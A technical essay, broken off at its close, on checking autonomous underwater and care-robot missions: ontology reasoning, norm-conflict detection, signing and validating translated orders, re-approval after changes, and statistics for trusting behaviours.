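Suppose that a planner wants to send a vehicle called Alpha on the search-and-sample mission. Alpha has a seabed sonar, a water sampler and a navigation unit, but nothing that can detect ships at the surface. The check should go as follows:

1. The mission has Constraint 5, which requires the robot to be able to detect surface contacts within 5,000 m.
2. Under M6, any vehicle that performs the mission must be able to identify Constraint 5.
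3. Under V4, Alpha could identify it if one of its features could test it, but none of them can.
4. Alpha is therefore unsuitable, and the planner must fit a sensor or choose another vehicle.

The last step is harder in OWL, which treats a missing statement as unknown, whereas many databases would treat it as false. This is called open-world reasoning. The file contains no statement that Alpha can identify Constraint 5. If the planner has entered that Alpha can perform the mission, a reasoner applying M6 will find no contradiction and will conclude that Alpha can identify Constraint 5.

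The planner can prevent this by stating explicitly that Alpha cannot identify Constraint 5. Another option is a separate query that lists every constraint without a matching *canIdentify* link, which treats any unstated link as false. The NPS group already queries its missions in SPARQL, a standard query language for this kind of data.

M6 refers to constraints on the mission, which leaves a further gap for constraints that apply only to some goals. The group suggests adding a rule that a constraint on a goal also applies to the mission containing it. Taken literally, this rule would clash with C3, because Constraint 4 would pass up from Goal 1 to the mission and back down to Goal 5, which planners had left out. The software would have to distinguish between a constraint that appears somewhere in a mission and one that applies to all of it.

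### Where OWL falls short

The group reports that three of its rules are hard to express in OWL 2, the version it used: M6, M7 (a vehicle must be capable of every goal in the mission) and V5 (a vehicle is capable of a goal if it meets all the goal's requirements). The difficulty is in expressing "every" and "all". These rules are also the ones used to match a vehicle to a mission, so OWL is weakest at the check that matters most to an operator. In 2017 the group described this as ongoing work.

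Checking the rule against loops requires a separate program. In OWL, the group could declare that no goal comes immediately after itself, but this does not catch a loop through two or more goals. The rule has since become less strict. The pirate mission in the 2020 report needs repeated decisions, and in the 2022 paper Brutzman and colleagues allow loops as long as time-outs guarantee that the mission ends. A checker for these newer missions has to confirm that every loop has a limit, and people have more runs to rehearse.

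The 2022 paper also reports two ways in which OWL can lead to false conclusions. One is open-world reasoning, which can add unspecified elements to a mission. For example, if a file describes a mission with no constraints, the reasoner infers from the symbols of M3 that the mission has an unstated constraint, rather than reporting an error.

OWL also allows two names to refer to the same thing. Suppose a typing error gives the mission two starting goals, Goal 1 and Goal 3, when M1 permits only one. Unless the file states that they are different, the reasoner concludes that they are the same goal instead of reporting the error a planner would expect.

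In 2017 the group partly addressed the problem of missing information by using the reasoner to determine whether a set of orders qualified as a mission, rather than declaring in advance that it was one. Orders missing a required part would then fail to qualify. By 2022 Brutzman and colleagues were exploring SHACL, a standard for checking whether data has a required form. SHACL can report a missing entry as an error, which would suit mission orders better because an operator wants to know about anything missing.

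### What a pass proves

Brutzman and colleagues write in the 2022 paper that their ontology can validate that the robots comply with their constraints in every run of the mission. This is true only under some large assumptions. They also explain that the meaning of each constraint, including the signs that a violation is imminent, lies outside the model. The reasoner treats "stay 1,000 m from ships" as just a label, so if someone changed the distance to 10 m, the orders would still pass.

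If the checks work as intended, a pass shows that the orders have the right structure, that someone has listed the vehicle as able to complete each goal and identify each constraint, and that these statements do not contradict each other. It does not show that the list is accurate, which requires evidence from tests of the vehicle. It also does not show that the constraints are strict enough, that the vehicle will detect trouble in time, or that the fallback is safe. An operator could reasonably refuse to launch a mission because it failed the checks, but passing them is a weak reason to approve it.

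Other software checks in more detail whether a vehicle can do its mission. *High-level Mission Specification and Planning for Collaborative Unmanned Aircraft Systems using Delegation* (Doherty, Heintz and Kvarnström, 2013) describes a system for research drones at Linköping University in Sweden. An operator might ask for a scan of an area from a height of 30 to 50 m, followed by a landing at one of several bases. The software then uses constraint solving, a search for values that satisfy all the conditions at once, to find out whether the available aircraft can do it. Doherty and colleagues point out that a mission designer may not know enough about each aircraft to tell whether it can meet a deadline. Checking *canExecute* links would miss this problem, because an aircraft may be capable of every goal and still run out of time.

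### Rules with "unless"

An NPS constraint ends a goal when the robot is about to break the constraint. SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules can instead specify how a robot should respond to a situation, in the form "when this happens, do that within a certain time, unless some condition holds". Like constraints, they don't change the robot's overall objectives but govern how it responds to conditions it meets along the way, as *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains.

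Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, work through three rules for a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home:

- At mealtimes, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is busy, in which case remind them later.
- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
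- When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the user does not agree, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

The last two rules can conflict, although each looks reasonable. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The robot must call by the third minute, but it may not call until the fourth. The rules conflict in this way whenever the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to 1 minute, which always leaves the robot time to respond to the alarm.

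This removes the contradiction but reduces the user's autonomy. If someone has fallen and wants to be left alone, the robot now has to respect that wish for only one minute, after which it may call anyway. The planners could instead keep the 4-minute ban and add an exception for fire. Software can detect that two rules conflict, but people have to decide which one should give way. In the NPS scheme the operator makes that choice, so a technician who changed the 4 to a 1 without telling the operator would be making the operator's decision.

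Another check found a worse fault in the last rule. An unconscious person cannot agree to anything, so the rule would stop the robot from calling for help when the user needed it most. Calinescu and colleagues changed the exception so that it applies only if the user is responsive and does not agree. The robot then needs a way to tell whether the user is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. A robot can follow a rule only if it can detect the conditions in it, and the NPS group's *canIdentify* relation expresses the same kind of dependence.

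Even the word "unless" needs a careful definition. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a healthcare robot that must open the curtains when asked, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. The second exception overrides the first, so the robot opens the curtains for a highly distressed user even if they are undressed. Some earlier work treated "A unless B" as "A or B". With two exceptions, the result then depends on how the programmer groups them. One grouping lets the robot leave the curtains closed if the user is either undressed or distressed, and another only if the user is both. Neither matches the rule's intended meaning. The paper avoids this with a fixed chain in which each exception has its own condition and action.

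### Checking rules against each other

Automatic checkers look for faults like these by searching through possible courses of events. To test whether a rule is redundant, the software searches for a case that breaks it but obeys all the others. If no such case exists, the other rules already guarantee that this one is obeyed. To test for an outright conflict, the software searches for a case in which the rule applies and the robot obeys every rule. If no such case exists, the robot will break some rule whenever this one applies. Many conflicts arise only in particular circumstances, as with the smoke alarm, so the software also looks for moments when one rule requires an action and others forbid it for the whole time allowed.

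*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of redundancy. One rule tells the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is undressed. A second rule, with the same exception, makes it send a signal when it gets the request, and a third makes it open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. The second and third rules together make the first unnecessary. The redundancy does no harm by itself, but someone may later change one version of the instruction and forget the other.

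The checker also tests whether a set of rules is too strict or too weak. Its users list what the robot must remain able to do and what must never happen. With a simple model of distances, the same method could help with the NPS constraints. If a planner listed the rendezvous as something the robot must be able to do, the software could report that Constraint 6 prevents it.

Feng and colleagues tried the checker on nine projects, including a care robot, a drone that looks for tree diseases and a system that monitors drivers' attention. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules for them, with 111 exceptions. They reviewed and agreed on the rules together before running the software, which then helped them find 62 issues. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same tool, reports 40 issues for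 233 rules and does not explain the difference. Either way, there was at least one issue for every six rules after people with relevant expertise had agreed on them. This is fairly strong evidence that human review alone is not enough. But the eight people also co-wrote the 2024 paper, and some of the issues were redundancies, which matter less than conflicts.

The checker can also report no conflicts when some exist. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses some conflicts in which no rule directly blocks an action that another requires.

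Users also have to understand the faults the software reports. Kolyakov and colleagues found that earlier reports hid the cause of a conflict among irrelevant sensor values, and their new version removes more than 80% of these. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor all resolved problems faster with it. Four people are too few to show much, and the trial measured how long they took, not whether their corrections were ethically better.

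Some conflicts appear only when circumstances change during a task. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that is monitoring a patient outdoors when a new consent profile takes effect. The profile forbids outdoor tracking, but stopping would defeat the goal of monitoring the patient's vital signs, so the controller gets stuck. An NPS mission graph handles this better in one respect, because every goal must have a branch for constraints. The robot would at least have a next step, although the planners might have chosen the wrong one.

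A particular robot may be unable to follow a set of rules even when the rules are consistent with each other. Calinescu and colleagues describe checking a robot's design against the rule about falls. In the faulty design, the robot does not respond immediately to a fall if it is fetching ingredients. The software produced a sequence of events in which the robot abandons the ingredients three minutes after the user falls and calls for help two minutes later, which is one minute too late. The check goes further than a *canIdentify* link because it includes the timing of the robot's response. But it tests a model of the robot, and the real one may be slower.

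### Can anyone prove a rule-based mission correct?

After its experience with Phoenix, the NPS group concluded that nobody can, in general, prove a mission correct if software derives it from rules while the robot is working. SLEEC rules challenge this view, because software can check much about them before a robot uses them.

In 2017 the group supported its claim by comparing mission rules to mathematical axioms. It wrote that Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that even integer arithmetic cannot have any axiomatic basis. Gödel proved the narrower result that, for any consistent set of axioms that a program could list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some statements about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. Arithmetic still has axioms, and mathematicians routinely prove theorems from them. Some weaker systems, such as arithmetic with addition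 but no multiplication, avoid the problem.

An operator needs answers to a few questions about one mission, such as whether the robot could ever attack without permission, rather than a set of rules that settles every possible question. Gödel's theorem does not prevent us from answering those few questions.

Work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 supports the group's position better. They showed that no procedure can determine, for every statement in predicate logic (the logic of "every" and "some"), whether it follows from a given set of axioms. So no checker can handle every set of rules. But an engineer can still prove things about a particular set, just as a programmer can prove that a particular program will stop even though no method can do this for every program.

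The NPS group made its mission graphs checkable by restricting what they could contain, and rule writers can restrict their rules in the same way. If a mission depends on 20 yes-or-no facts and the rules mention nothing else, there are about a million possible situations, and a computer can work out what the rules require in each.

The Mission Execution Ontology is a set of rules and facts written in description logic, a part of predicate logic restricted so that a reasoner can always reach an answer. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) similarly translates SLEEC rules into classical logic, so that software can check whether the rules are consistent and combine them with the robot's observations to work out what the robot must do.

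The group also warned that a contradiction among the rules could make a robot's behaviour unpredictable and dangerous. The faults in the nine SLEEC projects suggest that this worry is realistic and a good reason to check rules before launch, but it doesn't show that such checks are impossible.

The most direct counterexample is *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016), by Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues. They built a software agent that chooses between plans using an ethical policy, which ranks the principles that a plan might break. For example, a policy could rank harm to people as worse than damage to property, so that a drone low on fuel would land on an empty shed rather than a busy road. They then used model checking to search the agent's possible choices and verify that it always picks the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs.

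The proof has much the same limits as a pass from the NPS ontology. People have to supply the ranking and say which principles each plan would break. If the agent wrongly believes that the road is empty, it can land there and still satisfy everything that Dennis and colleagues proved. Checking also becomes harder as the number of beliefs and plans grows. But the agent chooses between ethical principles while it operates, and its designers proved that it chooses as they intended, so the claim that nobody can prove such a system correct is too strong.

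The NPS group has a better case on foresight. An operator may know that an agent will always choose the least bad plan without knowing which plan that will be. Software can identify the plan for any particular situation, but there may be far too many situations for a person to go through. The operator can read the next step directly from a small mission graph, which is a good reason to use one when the mission allows it. This advantage shrinks as the graph grows, because the operator then has to rely on software too.

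## Keeping the approved mission unchanged until the robot runs it

An operator can read and approve a small mission graph, but the approval means little unless the robot runs that same mission. Between the operator and the robot, several programs usually turn the orders into a file, convert the file into the vehicle's own commands, and combine those commands with charts and control code. An error at any of these steps can change what the robot does without changing the operator's copy. The NPS group's requirement of consistent clarity is meant to prevent this.

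### Translation in the group's own work

The group has been inconsistent about whether approved orders must be recoded before a robot runs them. Early in the 2012 paper, Brutzman and colleagues describe a process in which a senior mission specialist approves the orders after rehearsal. A series of robot specialists then recodes them step by step into a form the robot can run, with one named person accountable for the code at each level. In the conclusion, however, they write that the approved Prolog orders could eventually run in real robots without recoding.

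Whether the mission is recoded affects who is responsible for a mistake. When a chain of specialists translates the operator's orders into code, the operator is responsible for the orders and the specialists for the translations. A wrong depth in the final code might be the fault of someone who never saw the whole mission. Without recoding, the only version of the mission is the one the operator has read.

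By the 2017 draft of its journal article, the group had ruled out the chain of specialists. It wrote that an operator's understanding of the mission is not enough if software later translates the mission into vehicle commands. The mission must be in a form the vehicle accepts.

But the project still translates its missions. It writes them in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), which uses XML, a general format for labelled data. AVCL exists because different vehicles use different file formats. Davis argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL)* that these differences prevent the vehicles from working together effectively. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare*, Brutzman (2020) describes AVCL as directly convertible to and from many robot command languages. In the same report, Brutzman and colleagues also convert AVCL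 missions into Lisp and Prolog for rehearsal, and into OWL for the ontology checks.

People rehearse one copy of the mission, the reasoner checks another, and the vehicle may run a third. If a conversion script left out a constraint, the ontology check could pass a mission that differs from the one the vehicle runs. In the simplified AVCL example in Brutzman's slides, each goal has branches for success and failure but none for a constraint. A script written for such files could silently drop the constraint branch from a newer mission.

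The group's simulator, AUV Workbench, comes closer to the strict requirement. It has a Java library that reads AVCL directly, so a vehicle with a similar reader on board could run the same file that the operator approved. The reader might still misinterpret the file, but engineers can test it thoroughly once because it doesn't change between missions, whereas a specialist who recodes every mission by hand can make a new mistake each time. Reading AVCL on board is the better design for new vehicles, though many existing ones accept only their own formats.

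### One goal from English to vehicle commands

The first goal of the search-and-sample mission shows how much detail people and software add before the robot runs it. The 2017 draft has a version of this goal for Aries, the group's second vehicle.

| Stage | Goal 1 |
|---|---|
| Mission orders | Go to Area A and search it |
| Detailed description in English | Search a rectangle of 500 m by 3,000 m for several targets, at a depth of 25 to 50 m, with a 0.8 probability of detection |
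| AVCL | A search goal with the same rectangle and probability, and a depth range of 25 to 75 |
| Commands for Aries | A list of waypoints, each made up of 11 numbers |

Davis (2005) describes the Aries format in *Automated Parsing and Conversion of Vehicle-Specific Data into Autonomous Vehicle Control Language*. The file contains only numbers. For each waypoint, they include its position, the depth or height above the seabed, the speeds of the two propellers and a time limit. If Aries searched the rectangle in lengthwise lanes 50 m apart, it would need 10 lanes and 20 waypoints, and few operators could find a wrong depth among the resulting 220 unlabelled numbers.

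On the NPS view, the operator doesn't have to read these numbers, because engineers have already tested the search behaviour that plans the lanes. This is reasonable as long as the behaviour receives the values the operator chose. In the draft, one of those values, the depth range, changes from 25–50 m in the English to 25–75 m in the XML.

No robot ran this example, and the printed article may have corrected it. But the error is realistic and could matter at sea. If the operator chose 50 m because the chart shows rocks at 60 m, a robot with a 75 m limit could hit them. If 75 m was the correct limit and the target lay at 70 m, a robot that stayed above 50 m might miss it.

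The two versions also put the search area in different places. The rectangle's northwest corner is at 36.7° north in the English and 36.69° in the XML, a difference of about 1.1 km. If the long side runs north to south, a robot following the XML would miss more than a third of the area described in English.

### Which checks would catch the wrong depth

A syntax check would not catch it. AVCL has a schema that specifies which labels a file may contain and what kind of value each takes. The Naval Postgraduate School's *element DepthBlock*, a reference page for AVCL 3.1, lists two required values for a depth range, a minimum of zero or more and a maximum above zero. Both 50 and 75 pass, and those two rules would even accept a minimum of 75 with a maximum of 25.

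The schema should catch a different mistake in the same example. The XML labels the longitude "y", a label that AVCL uses for positions on a local grid. The schema defines which labels belong together, so a checker can reject the wrong one, but it can't check whether a depth is the one the operator intended. Some labels are also defined too loosely. A misspelt vehicle type would pass, for example, because the Naval Postgraduate School's *element AVCL*, which covers version 2.0, allows any text there, with a note to restrict it later to a fixed list.

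The ontology check would miss the changed depth, as it would miss a changed distance from ships. A rehearsal at the keyboard would also miss it, because the command is "Search Area A" in either case. The group's constraint on shipping lanes sets only a minimum depth of 20 m, which both depth ranges satisfy. A simulation would show the robot descending towards 75 m, but someone would have to notice this and remember that the limit was 50 m.

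The most direct remedy is to maintain only the XML and have software generate the English from it. The operator would then read "search between 25 and 75 m" and approve or correct it. The operator might still overlook a wrong number, so for important values a second planner could enter the orders separately and a program could list any differences. Planners could also record the vehicle's depth limit and the depth of the seabed, which would let software reject some ranges without knowing what the operator intended.

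### Signing the orders

Once the operator has approved the right file, a digital signature can show whether anyone has changed it. Software calculates a hash of the file, a short code that in practice changes if even one character of the file does. It then uses a private key, which only the operator controls, to turn the hash into a signature. The vehicle carries the matching public key and uses it to check the signature against the file it has received. If someone has changed 50 to 75 on the way, the check fails and the vehicle can refuse the mission.

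XML needs an extra step because two files with the same content can order or space the values inside a tag differently. Before calculating the hash, the software puts these details into a standard form so that they don't affect the signature, a process called canonicalization. Canonicalization keeps the spacing between tags, however, so re-indenting a signed file will normally invalidate the signature.

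In the 2020 report, Brutzman and colleagues describe a design that compresses structured XML, signs it and then encrypts it, and they stress that the order matters. Compression is useful because naval links are often slow and intermittent, and it has to come before encryption because well-encrypted data has no patterns left to compress. Signing before encryption attaches the signature to the orders themselves, so it still applies after the vehicle has decrypted them. They describe the combination as partially demonstrated.

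An XML signature can cover all or only part of a file. In the version of AVCL that Davis describes, the units of measurement are in a different part of the file from the goals. If the operator signed only the goals, someone could change the units from metres to feet without invalidating the signature. The robot would then search between about 8 and 23 m, and could break the 20 m minimum near a shipping lane.

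A valid signature also doesn't show that the orders are for this vehicle or still current. In AVCL 2.0 the date and the vehicle's number are both optional, and the number defaults to 0. An enemy who had recorded last month's signed orders could send them again, and the signature would still be valid. The signed part of the file should therefore identify the vehicle and the period in which it may run the mission.

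The 2020 report also proposes, as future work, a distributed ledger, which is a shared record of messages that no single participant can secretly alter. Brutzman and colleagues imagine an enemy who captures a friendly robot, disables its safety locks and sends it to attack a neutral ship. In an investigation, the ledger would help the original commander prove that someone else gave the order, but it would not stop the attack.

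The main limit of a signature is that it covers only the file the operator signed. If software on shore then converts that file into waypoints, the vehicle receives a new file that the operator has not signed. A technician could sign the new file, but that would show who produced it, not whether it means the same as the original.

### Comparing the translation with the original

Where a vehicle does need a translation, a separate program can check each one against the original. Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced this approach in *Translation Validation* (1998). It means engineers don't have to prove that the translator always works. If the program finds a mismatch or can't decide, engineers reject the translation.

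This suits mission graphs because they are small and finite. In the notation of the Mission Execution Automaton, δ gives the next state, γ gives the command for each state and τ gives its constraints. Let δ′, γ′ and τ′ be the same functions in the translated mission, and let h match each original state with its translated counterpart. The checker has to confirm that h matches the starting states and the endings, and that for every goal g and response r:

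- h(δ(g, r)) = δ′(h(g), r), so the same response leads to the matching next state
- γ(g) = γ′(h(g)), so the command is the same, including values such as depth
- τ(g) = τ′(h(g)), so the same constraints apply

If all of this holds, the two missions start in matching states, issue the same command there and stay in matching states after every response, so they behave identically at this level in every possible run. For five goals with three outcomes each, the checker compares 15 transitions, five commands and five sets of constraints. This comparison would have caught the mismatch in the 2012 paper, where the printed program has 18 runs and the logged program has 19.

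The commands are harder to compare when γ and γ′ use different languages. One solution is to convert the vehicle's file back into AVCL and compare the result with the approved version. Davis wrote software that could do this conversion for the mission files of four underwater vehicles (Aries, Phoenix, Seahorse and REMUS).

His examples also show why a round trip can fail. A Seahorse command to travel at 4 knots becomes a propeller setting of 75 in AVCL. The speed this setting produces depends on the vehicle and the water, so software converting the command back could not recover the planner's original 4 knots. The meaning of a Phoenix command can depend on earlier ones. If a waypoint does not specify how close the vehicle must get, Phoenix uses the last distance set, so a new command near the start of a mission can change a much later waypoint.

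Some commands have no equivalent in AVCL. Davis stores these as "meta commands", which keep the original wording for the vehicle that uses it. Most conversions to other vehicles' formats ignore them. For REMUS, they include the range of the sidescan sonar, an important setting in a search. A safer converter would stop and report anything it couldn't express. Converting a mission to another format and back would reveal such omissions, but not an error that both converters share. If both treated depths as feet, the mistakes would cancel out and the files would match.

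### Compilers with a proof

A stronger approach is to prove that the translator itself preserves meaning. The best-known example is CompCert, a compiler for a large part of C, a language common in control software. In *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009), Xavier Leroy describes his computer-checked proof that any machine-level code CompCert produces behaves only in ways the original program allows.

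The proof assumes that the original program avoids operations that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of a list. It also relies on mathematical descriptions of C and the processor, and it does not cover some steps, such as linking the pieces of a program together. Still, there is good evidence that the proof made a practical difference. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues tested C compilers with random programs and reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. After about six years of processor time, they had found no case in which the then-current version of CompCert produced wrong code, though they had earlier found errors in parts that the proof did not cover.

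CompCert would give engineers good reason to trust that a robot's compiled software matches its source code. It would not check the conversion from AVCL to waypoints, or detect that a depth limit in the source code had been changed from 50 m to 75 m.

*VeriPhy* (2018), by Brandon Bohrer, Yong Kiam Tan and colleagues, presents a tool that starts with a mathematical model of how a machine moves. An engineer first proves that the model is safe, for example that a robot always stops before an obstacle. The tool then generates a program that checks each command from the robot's ordinary controller and substitutes a safe one if necessary. The proof accounts for rounding in the computer's arithmetic and extends to the machine code, which a verified compiler produces.

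The guarantee depends on the world behaving as the model predicts. VeriPhy also generates checks that compare the robot's measured motion with the model, but these depend on the sensors, and the original proof no longer applies once the motion departs from the model. Bohrer and colleagues tried the system on an ordinary ground robot. Their result preserves a chosen safety property, which is narrower than a proof about a whole mission, but for a constraint such as a minimum distance, that property may be what the operator cares about most.

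The NPS group has no comparable proof for its AVCL conversions. A proof for the branches is probably possible, since a mission graph already has an exact mathematical meaning. A proof for the behaviours would be much harder, because showing that two vehicles "search" in the same way would require a definition of searching precise enough to cover different sonars, currents and seabeds.

### Changes outside the mission file

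A mission can also change when its file does not, because the file depends on things stored elsewhere. In one of Davis's REMUS examples, two waypoints depend on a location called WPT, whose coordinates appear separately. If a technician edits those coordinates, both waypoints move, although the commands that mention WPT stay the same. Similarly, editing a chart could change "Area A" if the chart defines its boundaries. New firmware might change how the vehicle responds to a propeller setting of 75, and a retrained ship detector might stop recognising small boats.

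Version control helps people track such changes by storing each version of a file and recording who changed it and when. The NPS group keeps its missions and their converted copies this way. The Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI), which operates its own underwater robots, does something similar. *Migrating XML scripts to TethysL* describes how MBARI staff convert old XML missions into its newer mission language by machine, refine the result by hand and then add it to a shared store. A person could most easily change a mission's meaning while refining it by hand, and the stored versions let a reviewer see what changed after the mission was added.

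A history of the mission files alone is not enough. Before launch, software could list the exact versions of the mission, charts, firmware, behaviour code and settings, with a hash for each. The operator would sign this list as well as the orders, and the vehicle would refuse to start if anything on board did not match. The check would catch a swapped chart or an unplanned update, but it would not show whether the new version was better or worse, so people need a rule for what to do after a mismatch.

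### When the operator should approve the mission again

Under the NPS account of responsibility, the operator should approve the mission again whenever a change could affect something they relied on when they approved it. Asking for approval after every change would be simpler, but operators who get many trivial requests may stop reading them. Changes could reasonably be divided as follows.

| What changes | What should happen before launch |
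|---|---|
| A goal, branch, constraint, time-out or value such as depth | The operator approves the mission again |
| A chart or named location | Software lists the differences along the route, and the operator approves again if there are any |
| Firmware, behaviour code or a ship detector | Engineers repeat the relevant tests, and the operator approves again if performance or limits have changed |
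| The conversion software | A checker compares the new translation with the approved mission, and the operator steps in only if they differ |
| Comments or layout | Software confirms that nothing else has changed, and the operator signs the new file without reviewing the mission again |

The engineer who made a change should not be the only one who decides that it is harmless. A small adjustment to a search pattern may look purely technical, but it could take the robot closer to a shipping lane than the operator expected. Software can help by repeating the simulations with the old and new versions and showing the operator only the runs that differ.

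Refusing all changes would also be dangerous. If a new chart shows a wreck in Area A, a robot still using the approved chart could run into it. While the robot is in port, it is sensible to delay the launch until the operator has seen the new chart, but this is not possible once the robot is submerged. The robot also needs orders for what to do if it surfaces during a mission and receives an update, such as continuing with the old version, waiting for approval or going home.

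A change of supervisor raises the same problem even if no file changes. Brutzman suggests that control of a robot following a lifeboat could pass to another ship partway through the mission. The second commander did not approve the original orders, so they need to read and accept them before taking over if they are to answer for the rest of the mission.

### The European rule on software changes

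The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) makes some of this record-keeping a legal duty for the machines it covers. A machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of changes to its software or settings, legitimate or not. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. The log of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years after each upload, so that authorities can check compliance. The regulation's main date of application is 20 January 2027, corrected from 14 January 2027.

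These rules would not apply to the NPS group's naval robots, even in Europe. The regulation excludes machines designed specifically for military purposes and generally excludes means of transport on water. It is more relevant to robots in factories and warehouses.

The regulation also requires less than consistent clarity does, because it does not make an operator approve each mission again after an update. Someone who makes a change that the manufacturer did not plan may take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. Changing the depth limit in one day's orders would rarely meet those conditions. The log could help an investigator find out which software was running when a robot caused harm, but an operator who wants to know before launch which software will run needs a check that can stop the robot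 from starting.

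## What it takes to trust a primitive behaviour, alone and in combination

A robot may follow its operator's signed orders exactly and still fail at the first goal. "Search Area A" is one line in the mission graph, but to carry it out, the software has to plan lanes, steer the vehicle and interpret sonar echoes. The NPS account of responsibility assumes that other people have already shown this software to be reliable, and a *canExecute* link in the ontology records only that someone believes it is. Engineers can support that belief with proofs, simulations and trials at sea.

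### Proof, simulation and sea trials

A proof covers every case in its model. Engineers can often prove that a search stops at its time-out, or that it never commands a rudder angle the vehicle can't reach, because both depend mainly on the software. Proving that the search finds its target is much harder, because that also depends on the water, the seabed and the sonar.

In *Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments*, Lyons, Arkin and colleagues point out that many proofs about robots leave out the environment. Such a proof might show that a bomb-disposal robot has cut the power wire, but not that the bomb has failed to explode. They also warn against assumptions hidden in the property being verified. For example, an engineer might treat a stalled motor as proof of a collision, although motors also stall for other reasons.

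Engineers can simulate a search thousands of times, in whatever currents they choose, without risking the vehicle. The NPS simulator runs the robot's tactical and execution software in a virtual ocean, so it tests far more than a rehearsal at the keyboard does. But if its simulated sonar never picks up a false echo, the search will look better than it is.

Sea trials include effects that nobody thought to model, but they are slow and expensive, and engineers can't arrange a rare storm. It makes sense to search in simulation for conditions in which a behaviour fails, then check the simulator's predictions at sea. Brutzman and colleagues recommended in 2013 that simulation come before sea tests where possible.

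### Why 99% takes 299 trials

Suppose a behaviour succeeds with probability p on each trial, and the trials don't affect each other. The chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99, engineers need enough trials that a worse behaviour would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 trials without a failure. If each search takes three hours, the vehicle will spend about 37 days searching. A test plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials, and showing 99.9% reliability with no failures takes 2,995 trials.

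The result applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If the engineers ran all 299 searches in a calm bay, and one real mission in 20 takes place in a current where the search always fails, the real success rate can't exceed 95%. Engineers should therefore record the trial conditions, such as "over sand, in currents of up to 1 knot", along with the score.

Someone also has to judge each trial without relying on the robot's own report. Otherwise a behaviour that always reports success would pass all 299 trials. At sea, engineers can place targets at known positions. A simulator already has the true positions, but the scoring program can still be wrong.

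*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) examines such programs in simulated tests of robot arms. It defines a phantom success as a run that gets credit without fulfilling the instruction. Each test ends at the first state the program accepts, so an arm can get credit for moving an object through the right place without leaving it there. The opposite error is a silent failure, in which the robot fulfils the instruction in a way the program doesn't recognise. In safety testing, phantom successes are worse because they make an unreliable behaviour look trustworthy.

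### Contracts between behaviours

A behaviour contract states what must hold before a behaviour starts (its precondition) and what it guarantees when it finishes (its postcondition). One behaviour can safely follow another if the postcondition of the first guarantees the precondition of the second:

Post₁ ⇒ Pre₂

Two sound behaviours can fail in sequence if the first doesn't guarantee the conditions the second needs. Suppose a search behaviour and a water sampler have each passed 299 trials. The sampler needs the robot's position to within 10 m, and every one of its trials began with a fresh GPS fix, but the search doesn't guarantee a position that accurate. On the mission, the robot starts sampling after several hours under water, when its position estimate is wrong by 40 m. It goes to the wrong place and collects clean water from outside the polluted patch it was meant to sample.

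A mission-wide limit of 50 m on position error would not have prevented this. The planner could add a goal of surfacing for a new position fix between the two behaviours, or use a search behaviour that guarantees an error below 10 m.

*ManiSkillFormer* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in a robot arm pouring from a cup. The arm must grasp, move and rotate the cup, and a grasp that works for lifting may make the rotation impossible. When the researchers removed the contracts on geometry, the system often chose grasps without regard to the next step, and success dropped sharply at the rotation. With the contracts, more runs got through an 11-step task that included sorting toy bricks and emptying a cup.

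In a mission graph, the contract also has to cover failures and constraints, because the robot carries on after those too. With δ as the transition function, planners need to check for every goal g and response r that leads to another goal:

Post(g, r) ⇒ Pre(δ(g, r))

A failed behaviour often guarantees very little about the robot's state. A search that has timed out may have left the robot anywhere in Area A with an unknown amount of charge, so a good fallback should have as few preconditions as possible. Surfacing is usually safer than a second search because the robot can do it from almost anywhere, although it still needs clear water above.

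In the 2013 paper, Brutzman and colleagues write that goals are "composable in any combination" because each one ends in success or failure. This is true of the top-level program, which will always have a next step, but the vehicle may not be in a state to carry it out.

Software can compare contracts only if someone has written the physical conditions into them. ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software, has a standard action format that covers the goal, progress, result and cancellation. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that developers still have to add physical preconditions, rules on which task may use which hardware, and evidence that a task is complete.

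*Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agents* (2026) describes a check that a proposed plan has valid syntax, uses only known skills and gives them values of the right types. This would catch a missing depth, but not a position error of 40 m. The sampler would have to check its own position error before starting, as the skills in *Learning to Compose* (2026) check their preconditions. That paper describes its contracts as executable checks, not guarantees about states the robot hasn't observed. Such a check can still turn a wrong sample into a reported failure.

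### What researchers have proved about behaviour trees

Much of the mathematics of combining robot behaviours concerns behaviour trees, which have actions and conditions at the ends of their branches. Software repeatedly sends a signal called a tick down from the root, and each node that receives it returns "success", "failure" or "running".
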